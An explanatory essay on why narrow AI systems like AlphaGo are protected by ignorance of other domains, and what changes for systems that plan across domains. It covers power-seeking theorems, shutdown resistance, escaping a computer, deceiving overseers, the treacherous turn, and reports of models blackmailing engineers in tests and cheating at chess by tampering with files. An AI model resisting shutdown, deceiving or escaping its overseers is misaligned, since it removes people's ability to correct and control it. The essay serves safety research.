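# Cross-domain reasoning and the safety of narrow AI systems

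## What do narrow, general and consequentialist mean for an AI system?

According to one argument, a narrow AI system, which handles a single kind of task, is safe partly because it cannot reason about anything outside that task. A program that plays Go, for example, cannot plan to disturb its opponent's sleep. A system that could reason across many subjects would not have that protection. The argument draws heavily on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter they wrote for a Cambridge handbook, sets out the difference between narrow and general systems. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Arbital, a wiki that Yudkowsky helped to found.

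The programmer Alexei Andreev began building Arbital with Yudkowsky in January 2015, according to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky gives the aim as explaining hard subjects to readers with very different amounts of background, which Wikipedia does not attempt. The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, though they later turned to mathematics in the hope of reaching a wider public. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the writing to roughly 2015 to 2017 and lists Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the writers. The project closed in 2017, and the LessWrong team moved the pages to the forum in early 2025. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* credits Yudkowsky alone with about 250,000 words. The pages are explanatory essays, mostly by people who already thought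 advanced AI dangerous, and they report no experiments. In them, "current" AI means the AI of about a decade ago.

### Domains, narrow systems and general intelligence

A domain is a set of situations, actions and regularities that a system can represent and reason about. In chess, the situations are positions, the actions are legal moves, and the regularities include the rules and how one kind of position tends to lead to another. Human sleep is also a domain, which includes tiredness, noise and waking. A domain's boundary depends on what the system represents, and the world around it may contain much more. If a system represents tic-tac-toe only as marks on nine squares, the domain is small enough to explore completely. Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, contrasts this with playing against a person, whom the system might bribe or distract.

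A narrow system can model and act in one domain, or a few fixed ones, and cannot learn others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not play checkers or drive a car. A narrow system need not follow a script. Deep Blue's programmers could not store a reply to every position because there are far too many, and a program that repeated their own judgement would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its individual moves and instead expected that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

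A narrow system can also learn. When the Arbital pages were written, programs could already learn a variety of Atari video games with very little setup. *Advanced agent properties* still classes them as narrow because they could not go on to learn about mobile phones or internet security, or relate such subjects to one another.

General intelligence is the ability to learn many domains that were not built in, and to plan within and across them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain it with animals. A bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but cannot learn to build a hive. A human can learn to build both by watching them. The later version on Arbital also requires the learner to look at both structures and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb inside it. This matters because someone could master two crafts without applying what they learned from one to the other.

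The comparison slightly understates what animals can do. A rat can learn a maze that none of its ancestors ever ran, so the difference between species is one of degree, though a very large one. Humans can build skyscrapers and moon rockets despite having no inborn knowledge of either, since our distant ancestors never had to deal with them. Cantlon (2024), reviewing research on humans and other primates, finds human advantages across many domains and processes, including basic memory for objects. That is decent evidence that breadth is a feature of human minds and not the by-product of one special skill, but we can't infer from it whether a machine would acquire breadth in the same way.

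An AI system can be general without being human-level. It might lack people's evolved abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and do worse than an ordinary adult at most things, yet still learn domains that its makers never thought of. A general system can also be imperfect. People find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is by any objective measure the simpler problem. A trivial program can even solve some puzzles that a general reasoner cannot. If the puzzle is to recover a long random password from the output of a secure one-way function, a program that already stores the password can answer immediately, while even the most intelligent reasoner without it would have to guess.

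The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define general intelligence exactly, as a wiki page on the Alignment Forum (2022) explains. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this mathematically using a formal version of Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complex theories of the world. Yudkowsky's own phrase is "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that it does not quantify challenges and environments, as a formal definition would need to, but this does not seem to me a fatal flaw.

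The argument about safety depends on whether a program has particular abilities, such as the ability to learn what a telephone is for. Testing for these abilities doesn't require a scale for intelligence as a whole.

### Choosing actions for their consequences

In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that people should choose their actions by the outcomes they expect. In writing on AI, a system is consequentialist if it chooses its actions this way, whether or not it chooses well. A burglar who studies the alarm before breaking in is a consequentialist in this sense.

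According to Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a consequentialist system does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, an outcome it prefers. For example, a traveller goes to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow, whether or not they like airports. The system therefore has to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and output the actions it finds.

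In symbols, the system models P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given action X, and picks an X that makes a preferred Y likely. When forecasts are uncertain, a mere ranking of outcomes will not always settle the choice. Suppose a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and must choose between a move that certainly draws and one that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses. The ranking gives no answer. The player needs a number for the worth of each outcome, its utility U(Y), and can then choose the X with the largest value of

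Σ P(Y | X) × U(Y),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the risky move is worth 0.6 and the safe one 0.5. If a draw is enough to take the match, a draw also counts 1, and the safe move is better.

A chess program that searches ahead is a consequentialist about chess. It tries out its legal moves on an internal model of the board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and plays the move with the best expected result. But it compares only chess moves, and only by their effects on the board, so disturbing the opponent's sleep is not among its options.

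An observer might describe a weak chess program by its habits, such as pushing pawns or grabbing the centre. As the program improves, according to Arbital, no habit takes priority over winning, and the observer knows more about the result than about the next move. Eric Rogstad, who worked on the site, doubted this in a comment there. He imagined two superhuman programs that an expert could tell apart, one with the daring style of the champion Mikhail Tal and one with the defensive style of Tigran Petrosian. His doubt is reasonable, but style could decide between equally good moves without ever overriding the aim of winning. His example is therefore consistent with the definition, even if the claim about habits needs softening.

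The chess program searches forward from the moves available now. In backward chaining, a planner starts with the desired outcome and works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until it reaches something it can do immediately. In Arbital's example, the desired outcome is getting milk. The milk is at the supermarket, and getting there requires a car. Renting a car requires money, which the planner could get by winning a chess tournament. Winning the tournament requires winning games, and winning the current game requires a good move now. Each step toward the milk is an instrumental goal, a goal pursued because it helps achieve another. Each step also requires its own knowledge, since knowing chess openings doesn't help with renting a car, and a planner that knows nothing about one step cannot complete the chain.

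Cross-domain consequentialism means choosing actions by forecasting chains of effects that pass through several domains. This takes more than wide knowledge. A person may know about chess, prizes, cars and shops without connecting them. Another may be able to explain, when asked, how a bishop move could lead through a prize, a car and a shop to a carton of milk, but not want the milk. A cross-domain consequentialist makes the bishop move in order to get the milk. The same distinctions apply to AI systems, so a high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a system can plan, and a good plan written on request is weak evidence that it chooses its own actions that way. The chain may also include the system itself if it has strategic awareness, which is the knowledge that it is a program people can change or switch off.

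Some behaviour only looks as if it were based on a forecast. Arbital's term for this is pseudoconsequentialism, and the main example is natural selection. Spiders whose webs caught prey left more offspring, so the web design spread, although evolution has no model of flies. It is still a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs *because* the webs catch prey. The lack of a forecast becomes visible when the environment changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not change human DNA at once, because it had shaped that DNA in a world without birth control.

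A program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) may be like the spider. It need not predict what will happen if it moves the paddle. It may just repeat what won points before, and as long as the game stays the same, it will move the paddle as a program that makes predictions would. Changing the game is the obvious way to tell the two programs apart, but the test is imperfect because a program that predicts with an outdated model will also fail at first.

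An optimization process that doesn't forecast can also produce one that does, as natural selection did when it produced humans. *Consequentialist cognition* takes this as a reason to worry that any sufficiently hard optimization might produce explicit planning somewhere inside a system. The precedent shows that this can happen, but a single case that took hundreds of millions of years is weak evidence that any particular training run will produce planning.

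### Language models and agents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two broad stages. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The network thus learns the conditional probability of a continuation given a text, and at this stage it is not rewarded for the effects of its words on the world. The second stage is post-training, which Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. As with Pong, the reward alone is not enough to tell whether the model has learned to forecast or to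 repeat what scored well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes newer "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before a final answer and do particularly well in mathematics, coding and science. A model on its own only returns text. To make it an agent, developers run it in a loop with tools. Ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out any command in it, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back as text, from which the model produces its next step. Such agents can act with limited human oversight, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds them increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors.

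## Why does a superhuman Go program not try to tire its opponent?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The match lasted a week, and Lee had to sleep between games. A prank call in the middle of the night would have tired him and made AlphaGo more likely to win the next day. AlphaGo made no such call, and DeepMind did not need a rule to prevent one. According to Arbital, this is because the program planned only within the domain of legal Go moves. DeepMind had given it no model of telephones or human beings, and it could not learn about them.

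One of AlphaGo's neural networks suggested promising moves, another estimated which side would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both to explore sequences of moves and replies. These calculations dealt only with arrangements of stones, including the final arrangements that counted as wins. AlphaGo was therefore a consequentialist, but only about Go. Its forecasts of Lee Sedol's moves did not depend on whether he was rested or exhausted.

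Training by trial and reward could in principle teach a program to tire its opponents without the program predicting or representing fatigue. If it learned from thousands of games against people, and won long, complicated games more often because people tire, training would favour moves that led to such games. But DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then on games against versions of itself, which do not tire, so it had little opportunity to learn to play this way.

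### The logical game and the actual game

The logical game of Go consists of a board, a set of rules, and two players who can do nothing except make legal moves. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the actual game in a hotel in Seoul, and its result depended on many things besides the rules, including the computers AlphaGo ran on, the people who programmed it, Lee's professional pride, the prize money, how well he had slept, and the many things that could have woken him but didn't.

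Someone could intervene at any of these points. A player in an actual game of chess could annoy the opponent, bribe him with money or sweets, drug him, switch the pieces while he looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. None of these options exists in logical chess. *Rich domain*, another page of the wiki, calls a domain rich if people cannot easily rule out an event or the achievement of a goal from what they know of the domain's workings. Its scale runs from logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and logical Go, through actual tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet, to the real world. Actual tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, even though a child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, because the child's opponent can reach across and rub out a mark.

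A program can thus be easy to predict in the actual game even when its moves in the logical game are unpredictable. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice playing a powerful chess program, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and overturn the board.

A machine that works in traffic can also be narrow. Arbital's *Real-world domain* defines the real-world domain as all of reality, where a system may use any means that works. Driving is only a realistic domain. It involves continuous motion, time limits, imperfect sensors and surprises such as a deer on the road or a burst tyre, but a standard robot driver deals with all of these by steering, accelerating and braking. A robot that ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human driver would also get the car to its destination, but only the real-world domain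 includes those options. A messy environment therefore doesn't make a system general, and the robot driver remains narrow as long as it can consider only a few kinds of means.

AlphaGo was narrow in its actions as well as in its models. It could output only moves, and a person placed the stones for it. This restriction alone would not have been enough to protect Lee, because the moves were also events in a real game against a person. A program that understood fatigue could prolong a game it was already winning, or choose the more tangled of two equally good positions late in the day, without breaking a rule. Restricting a system's actions blocks only the plans that need other actions, such as telephoning someone, whereas ignorance of people blocks any plan that depends on understanding them, even one made up entirely of legal moves.

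### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how ignorance protects the opponent and what else could do so. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose the best plan on the board wins with probability 0.60 against a rested opponent. A call the night before ruins the opponent's sleep half the time, and a tired opponent loses with probability 0.80. With the call, the probability of winning is

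0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70.

A planner that models all this and whose only goal is to win will call. A planner with no model of sleep forecasts a 0.60 chance of winning whether it calls or not, so it has no reason to call even if someone connects it to a telephone. A planner that models telephones, sleep and tired players, but not how one affects another, also forecasts 0.60 either way.

Suppose the informed planner also assigns a penalty of 0.15 to disturbing people. Calling is then worth 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, which is less than 0.60, so the planner doesn't call. The ignorant planner doesn't call either, so someone who saw only that there was no call could not tell which of the two was playing.

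Preferences of this kind restrain most people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) grants that money would serve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve a goal.

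How much protection a preference gives depends on its size. Let *s* be the chance that the call ruins the opponent's sleep, *t* and *r* the chances of beating a tired and a rested opponent, and *c* the cost that the planner attaches to disturbing people. The planner calls if

*s* × (*t* − *r*) > *c*.

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so any cost above 0.10 would prevent the call. But a more capable planner might find a way to ruin the opponent's sleep every time and then always win. Its gain would be 0.40, so a cost of 0.15 would no longer stop it. Higher stakes have the same effect. If a win is worth 10 and the cost remains 0.15, even the original call gains 1.0.

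Thorstad calls an extreme version of this problem "rapid swamping". The agent values some goals so strongly that, in its view, a feasible amount of progress on them could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He accepts that developers may build agents with somewhat undesirable goals, but argues that no one has given good reason to expect goals that bad. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether he is right, because it shows only that a fixed dislike can be too small, and a developer might make the dislike very large.

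### Is a chess program interested in its electricity supply?

A chess program pursues instrumental goals, but only ones it can represent on its board. Many chess programs value mobility, the number of moves available to a side, because having more moves tends to help that side win. Electricity is more useful, since the program can't make any moves without it. But no arrangement of chess pieces corresponds to a power cut, so none of the lines of play the program examines ends in one, and it gives electricity no value.

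*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Self-preservation is one such goal, because an agent can often do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists. This gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons, other things being equal. AlphaGo shows why that qualification matters, since it planned better than any human at Go but could not recognise reasons that involved anything beyond the board.

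Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a much bolder claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he writes, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

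Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, that a chess robot plays no more chess once someone has turned it off. Any action that lets someone turn it off therefore scores very low by the robot's own standard, and the robot will act to prevent being turned off. Omohundro (2016) repeats the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* and reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding it.

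The claim is false for ordinary chess programs. They have been stronger than any human for many years, and they don't resist when people close them in the middle of a game. The nephew's inference is sound, but it depends on conditions that these programs do not meet. The program would have to represent that it can stop running and what would make it stop, and have some action that affects this. Its goal would also have to extend beyond the current game. If the goal is to find the best move in whatever position it receives, the program can't fall short of it by receiving no more positions. Shutdown would matter much more to the goal of a robot that aims to win as many games as possible over the next year, because the robot can't win games while it is off.

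Omohundro partly accounted for these conditions. In the talk he defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal, and he requires "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He also limits his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, which he expects to converge on the same design through learning and self-improvement. Much of his argument depends on this expectation. AlphaGo is evidence against it as a general rule, because the program learned only about Go even as it improved enough to beat the best human players.

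Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He notes that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. A chess robot would similarly resist shutdown because it predicted that shutdown would interfere with its goals, so a program that cannot make this prediction would have no urge to survive.

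*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, responds to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined (the set of possibilities it can examine), so the program cannot, by definition, pursue those goals by other means. The post accepts that a program with a wider search space would find the tactics Omohundro describes, but regards this as begging the question. It argues that someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

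This is a good reply for ordinary chess programs, because their designers fix the search space in advance. It is much weaker for a system that can learn new domains, because such a system can widen its own search space without anyone deciding that it should. Language-model agents have cheated at chess by tampering with files. Once the conditions are spelled out, Omohundro and his critic agree about what a program confined to the board cannot do, but they disagree about whether a "chess robot" has to be such a program.

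### What the theorem about power-seeking proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this informal argument into mathematics. It studies finite Markov decision processes, which consist of finite sets of states and actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count.

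Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent had no control over where it started. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of ½, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

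They then compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, where the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, with the states relabelled. For most reward functions, the action that keeps more options open is at least as good. "Most" here means that shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the action with more options as versions that favour the other.

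A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose an agent can either enter shutdown, a state it can never leave, or settle in one of two other states. If the three rewards all differ, they can be arranged in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of these, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With a thousand alternatives, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

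Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a "game over" state forever, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Policies that maximize average reward therefore tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's usual score.

The theorem applies only where shutdown is a state of the decision process, so it does not support the claim about ordinary chess programs. Pac-Man's states include the ghosts but not the console's power cable, so the theorem implies a tendency to avoid ghosts but none to guard the cable. Someone could define a much larger process that included AlphaGo's power supply, the telephone network and Lee Sedol's bedroom, and the theorem would apply to it too if it had the required structure. But an optimal policy for that process would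 already deal perfectly with power supplies, telephones and sleeping people. The theorem therefore assumes the competence that AlphaGo lacked, and gives no reason to expect a Go program to acquire it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions limit it in other ways. In most real tasks an agent cannot observe the whole state, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so the shuffled versions are not equally likely in practice. Turner and colleagues still expect the main conclusions to generalise, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

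Thorstad objects to the way the theorem counts reward functions. He argues that an agent maximises the rewards it has, so counting shuffled versions of them reveals little about the agent unless its training could easily have given it one of those versions. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move about in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, and developers could make agents safe just by offering it to them. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

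Dreamland is a serious problem for reading the theorem as an estimate of how often real agents would resist shutdown. It does not affect the proof, and it does not refute Omohundro's inference for a system that understands its off switch, can do something about it and has something to gain from continuing to run.

### The argument as numbered premises

With the Go match as the example, the argument about narrowness runs as follows.

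1. The outcome of a real task has causes in many domains. The result of an actual game of Go depends on sleep, telephones, money and hardware as well as on skill at the board.
2. A system that chooses actions by forecasting their consequences will choose an action for the sake of an effect only if it can represent the action, the effect and the links between them.
3. A narrow system can represent one domain, or a few fixed ones, and cannot learn others.
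4. A narrow system therefore does not choose actions for the sake of effects that run through domains it cannot represent. AlphaGo had no reason to telephone Lee Sedol.
5. A general system can learn the missing domains and connect them in a single plan.
6. For some goals, a plan that runs through other domains works better than any plan confined to the task. In the worked example, the call raises the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.70.
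7. A system that chooses actions by their forecast consequences will adopt such a plan if it finds the plan and can carry it out, unless its preferences count against the plan by more than the plan gains.
8. Ignorance of other domains therefore cannot be relied on to protect people from a general system, and their safety depends on the actions available to it and on its preferences.

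## What protection goes when a system can reason across domains?

AlphaGo couldn't plan a midnight telephone call because it had no information about telephones or sleep, but narrowness also protects people in other ways. A narrow system has no information about its overseers or off-switch, so it can't plan around them. Because it works in a single domain, its engineers can list most of what might go wrong and test for it. A system can lose one of these protections and keep another. A Go program that learned about telephones and sleep but not about computers could plan the call without learning that anyone could switch it off.

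### Plans that run through several domains

Arbital gives the example of a program that escapes from its computer by manipulating its memory accesses to imitate a mobile phone signal. To find this plan, the program has to understand how memory accesses could produce such a signal. It also has to know that mobile phones exist, that they connect to the internet, and that the internet offers computing power it could use. To escape unnoticed, it must know that others will try to stop it.

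The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of domains a system knows. If a plan has four steps, each in a different domain, a system that knows four domains can form 24 sequences of domains, and one that knows ten can form 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040. Nearly all of these sequences will be useless, but each useful one covers many specific plans, and someone who checks the system's knowledge one subject at a time will miss them.

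A system that can represent a plan may still fail to find it, just as a person who knows the rules of chess can miss a mate in three. Arbital therefore limits its claim to strategies within the "effectively searchable range" of a system's actions. The protection that comes from failing to find a plan weakens gradually as a system learns more and searches better.

### The off-switch

According to Arbital, a system would resist someone pressing its off-switch if it had both strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism. With strategic awareness, the system would know that being switched off would make its goals less likely to be achieved, and cross-domain consequentialism would let it plan actions to keep itself running. A system with only strategic awareness might describe its off-switch accurately but do nothing about it, while a system with only the ability to plan would never consider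 the switch.

Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* adds that once a system can model its programmers as agents with beliefs and goals, even in a simplified way, it can look for ways to make them decide against shutting it down, or to keep them from learning things that would lead them to shut it down. Deception then becomes a possible plan. Programmers might teach a system the relevant facts, or a general system might learn them by itself. Arbital also considers a system that is good only at improving itself and makes itself general enough to learn them.

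The wiki's writers thought that the algorithms of their time could not usefully represent all this, even if someone tried to explain it. That judgement is out of date. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with fictional scenarios in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

A system can also learn to avoid interruption without strategic awareness, just as a program can learn Pong without forecasting. If people stop a cleaning robot whenever it enters the hall, it may learn to stay out simply because going there earned fewer points. Arbital mentions work by Orseau and Armstrong on whether reinforcement learners learn to avoid interruption.

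A system needs less knowledge to want to resist than to resist well, so it might roughly understand its situation before it has detailed skills. Arbital suggests that a few general facts could be enough to motivate it: there is a large world outside, the programmers have power over the system and can change its goals, and its success depends on its continuing to exist with its current goals. A system could know all of this without a working knowledge of internet security.

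A system with a rough grasp of people might make clumsy attempts to resist being changed, which would give its developers a useful warning. But a system with even a simple model of its programmers might predict that they would notice an attempt and change its goals. It would then do better to behave well until they could no longer stop it, which Arbital's *Context disaster* calls a treacherous turn. To do this, the system would need a motive, the ability to predict people's reactions, and a goal that stays the same while it waits. Some systems would probably give themselves away first, but the absence of clumsy attempts is only weak evidence that a system has no motive to resist.

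Other writers define this kind of awareness differently. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires a system's models to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment with reasonable accuracy. A system could know about its off-switch and still fall well short of this standard. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a more modest precondition for Carlsmith's argument, namely that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The second kind of knowledge would undermine testing, because a system that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

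### Reactors, toasters and unforeseen contexts

Engineers who build a nuclear reactor imagine the events that could happen inside it, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design it so that these events don't cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also give the example of a toaster, whose designer thinks about bread and how it reacts to the heating element. The toaster has no representation of its purpose, so if someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire.

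A toaster is dangerous in contexts its designer did not foresee, but it ends up in them only when people put it there. A general system can enter such contexts on its own, because its plans may lead it into a domain that neither its designers nor its users had in mind. Deep Blue falls between the two, because its programmers could not foresee its moves but knew it would consider only chess.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that designers cannot make a general system safe by listing acceptable behaviours. No short description of behaviour covers the millions of different things people do to feed themselves, but they all have the same result. Designers would likewise have to specify safe behaviour as actions whose consequences do not harm humans. A toaster cannot meet such a specification because it cannot foresee the consequences of toasting. This way of making a general system safe therefore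 requires foresight, which also makes the system harder to contain.

Cross-domain reasoning also changes what engineers have to check. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They admit this sounds bad but do not see what other guarantee a general system could have. Engineers might be able to tell from its design that it searches for solutions people would consider ethical, but not which solution it will find. They would have to verify what the system is trying to do, using a procedure that never certifies an unsafe system. They may not be able to tell this from behaviour alone, since the ignorant planner and the considerate one both left the Go player's telephone alone.

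One obvious reply, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the safety test objection, is that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaved well. *Context disaster* answers that random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about later draws from the same barrel, but give no such guarantee about a different one. A system that has become more capable, or has more actions available, is like a different barrel. The test environment may also leak, because the people observing the system connect it to the rest of the world. And if no system passes the tests, someone may eventually lower the standard.

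This is a good answer to the claim that testing settles the matter, but it does not show that testing is useless. Arbital accepts that we can learn something about one barrel from a similar one. How much we can learn depends on the system and on the change, and the barrel comparison cannot measure that. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's contrast is also a matter of degree. Reactor engineers sometimes miss things, and developers can reduce the number of ways a general system could go wrong by limiting what it can do.

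An accident involving a general system could differ in kind from a reactor accident. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the cleaners. A system with problematic goals might work against the people trying to correct it. Safety measures that protect against random failures may not stop a system that plans and looks for their weak points.

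### Blocking one bad plan

If developers notice a harmful plan in time, they can forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may not help for long. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and for a while it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it learns more, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine. They forbid every drug they can think of, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drugs, it considers paying people to administer them.

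Let U(X) be the value the AI assigns to action X, and P(X) the penalty the programmers attach to it. The AI picks the X with the largest value of

U(X) − P(X).

Suppose an AI values ordinary help at 10, heroin at 90 and cocaine at 85. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its value to −10, so cocaine becomes the best choice. The same penalty on cocaine makes ordinary help the best choice, and the problem appears to be solved. But if the AI then discovers a new drug worth 80, it will choose that, because the penalties lowered the value of two actions without changing why the AI valued them.

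The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, so that when one is blocked it can find another. The domain must be rich enough that the programmers cannot be sure they have described all the similar actions. The programmers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value. In logical tic-tac-toe, a programmer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Chess is far too large for that, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers needn't keep patching their definition of success.

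Even within a single domain, a system can find substitutes for a blocked strategy. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, quotes an account of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made each fleet hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that they could replace damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and later years, but the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. Eurisko's loopholes were all within the wargame, but a cross-domain planner could look for substitutes in any domain it knew about.

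In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubts that sensible developers would build a system to maximise an explicit goal while avoiding a list of forbidden solutions, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He takes the argument as a reason to avoid the design. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be over whether advanced agents, whatever their design, will search a rich set of options for the best one. He expects they will. Christiano's objection is persuasive against the heroin story, where the programmers persist with a plainly bad method, but it doesn't address a system that learns a goal in training its developers never wrote down.

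*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that a system should learn the general rule behind its patches. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and its owners add a rule against each, it could infer that it should not break vases. One commenter thinks a child would see this after a single scolding. Another warns that the simplest rule that fits the examples may be wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit its experience better than "do what people want".

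Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained the Claude Sonnet 4 model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refuses an unethical way of reaching its goal. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the tests contained very similar temptations. It fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values. But training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate measures that the researchers had held back. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

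These results support the worry that a patch may fix only the cases it resembles. They are weaker evidence for Arbital's explanation, since a model that never searched for a substitute may still misbehave in a new situation because its training didn't carry over. They also show that teaching a broader rule can work at least partly for these models, though Anthropic was assessing its own products.

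Arbital prefers allowing a limited set of approved strategies to forbidding bad ones. A system that may use only known medicines will not give people a newly invented drug. This restores some of the protection of narrowness, but it also rules out useful solutions that nobody has thought of yet, and finding such solutions is one of the main reasons to build a general system.

### Five conditions

For the protection to be gone, a system must meet five conditions.

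1. It knows about several domains, including those through which a harmful plan would run.
2. It can link them in a single chain of causes and effects.
3. It chooses its actions by forecasting their consequences.
4. It holds a goal long enough to act on the plan.
5. It has access to the actions that the plan requires.

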